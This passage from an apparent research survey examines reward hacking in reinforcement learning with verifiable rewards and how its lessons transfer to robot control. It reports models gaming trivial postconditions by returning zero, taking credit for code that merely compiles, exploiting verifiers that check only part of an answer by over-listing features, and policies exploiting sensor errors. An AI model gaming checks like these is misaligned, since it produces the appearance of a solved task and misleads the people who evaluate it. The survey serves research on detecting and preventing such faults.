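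SpecGuard would not have caught Tan's trivial postcondition, "the answer is not negative", because it is compatible with a full description of the task, which leaves no conflict to prove. The method would be more useful for comparing a task description with a benchmark score, since the two appear to conflict in two of Eureka's door tasks.

### Verifiers that accept too much

Some verifiers check only part of what matters. In one experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to produce a sequence of twelve digits, each a 1 or a 2, but the verifier checks only the last two. Only one of the 1,024 sequences that earn full reward is correct. Verifiers can also have bugs, such as accepting a program's printed output as evidence that the program works. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier for such bugs before training.

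Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured what different faults do to a trained model. Their task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that mattered. With only 124,416 possible requests, a program could calculate the correct explanations and score every answer exactly. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a series of faulty verifiers and tracked its exact score, which started at 0.731:

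| Verifier used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No fault | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the explanation | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate training runs. The second verifier doesn't penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to name too many. In one answer it named eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, this verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell. The verifier that lacked a rule did no measurable harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

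Before training, the researchers showed each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The second verifier did so in 20.8% of pairs, and the verifier that lacked a rule did so in 4.2%. This audit, combined with a short trial run and whether the verifier scored too high or too low, predicted the type of failure but not the amount of damage. The second verifier lowered the model's score by 0.218 points in the original experiment but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten replications.

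This kind of audit would also suit reward functions for robots, but like CARD's test, it can catch an exploit only if the examples include it. The researchers had included overlong explanations in their test pairs.

### Carrying the results over to control

These findings most plausibly apply to robots when a specification doesn't capture what was intended. A postcondition that permits zero and a key-and-door formula that omits the lava both give full reward to an unintended solution, and exact semantics and a sound verifier don't prevent this. Program specifications might be easier to get right than robot specifications, since they often describe a single correct output for each input, yet about half of those in *CLEVER* contained arguable errors. However, many robot instructions follow a few simple patterns that leave less room for mistakes.

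The remedies transfer less well to robot tasks. Huang and colleagues can produce wrong examples automatically because a deterministic program has only one correct output for each input. A robot can usually complete a task in many acceptable ways, so if a designer reroutes a successful trajectory, somebody has to decide whether the result is another success or a failure, such as walking across lava.

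Sensors and physics are a bigger obstacle. A proof about a program covers the program itself, but a proof about a robot covers a model of the robot and relies on the labelling function. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in software. In one experiment, their system had to prove a small formal model of the behaviour a repair required, and also had to repair the real project. At best, it proved 88.1% of the models, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's own tests. Sensor errors in control tasks, such as mistaking a shadow for a key, are also often more consistent than the random misreadings in the study of optimistic verifiers, so an agent can learn to exploit them.

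A verifier also judges a finished program only once, whereas a robot usually needs reward while it acts, and discounting, smoothing and summing that reward over time steps cause errors. The rarity of conversion errors in verified code is therefore no evidence that they are rare in control. The one clear case in verified code, Tan's credit for compiling, arose when the reward became denser.

The rates of gaming also don't carry over to robot control. A language model can read the specification and may recognise a trivial postcondition at once, while a robot's policy network has to find a loophole by trial and error, so some loopholes in control may go unexploited for a long time. But Tan's model could also read a plain description of each task, which most policy networks can't, and it still learned to return zero.
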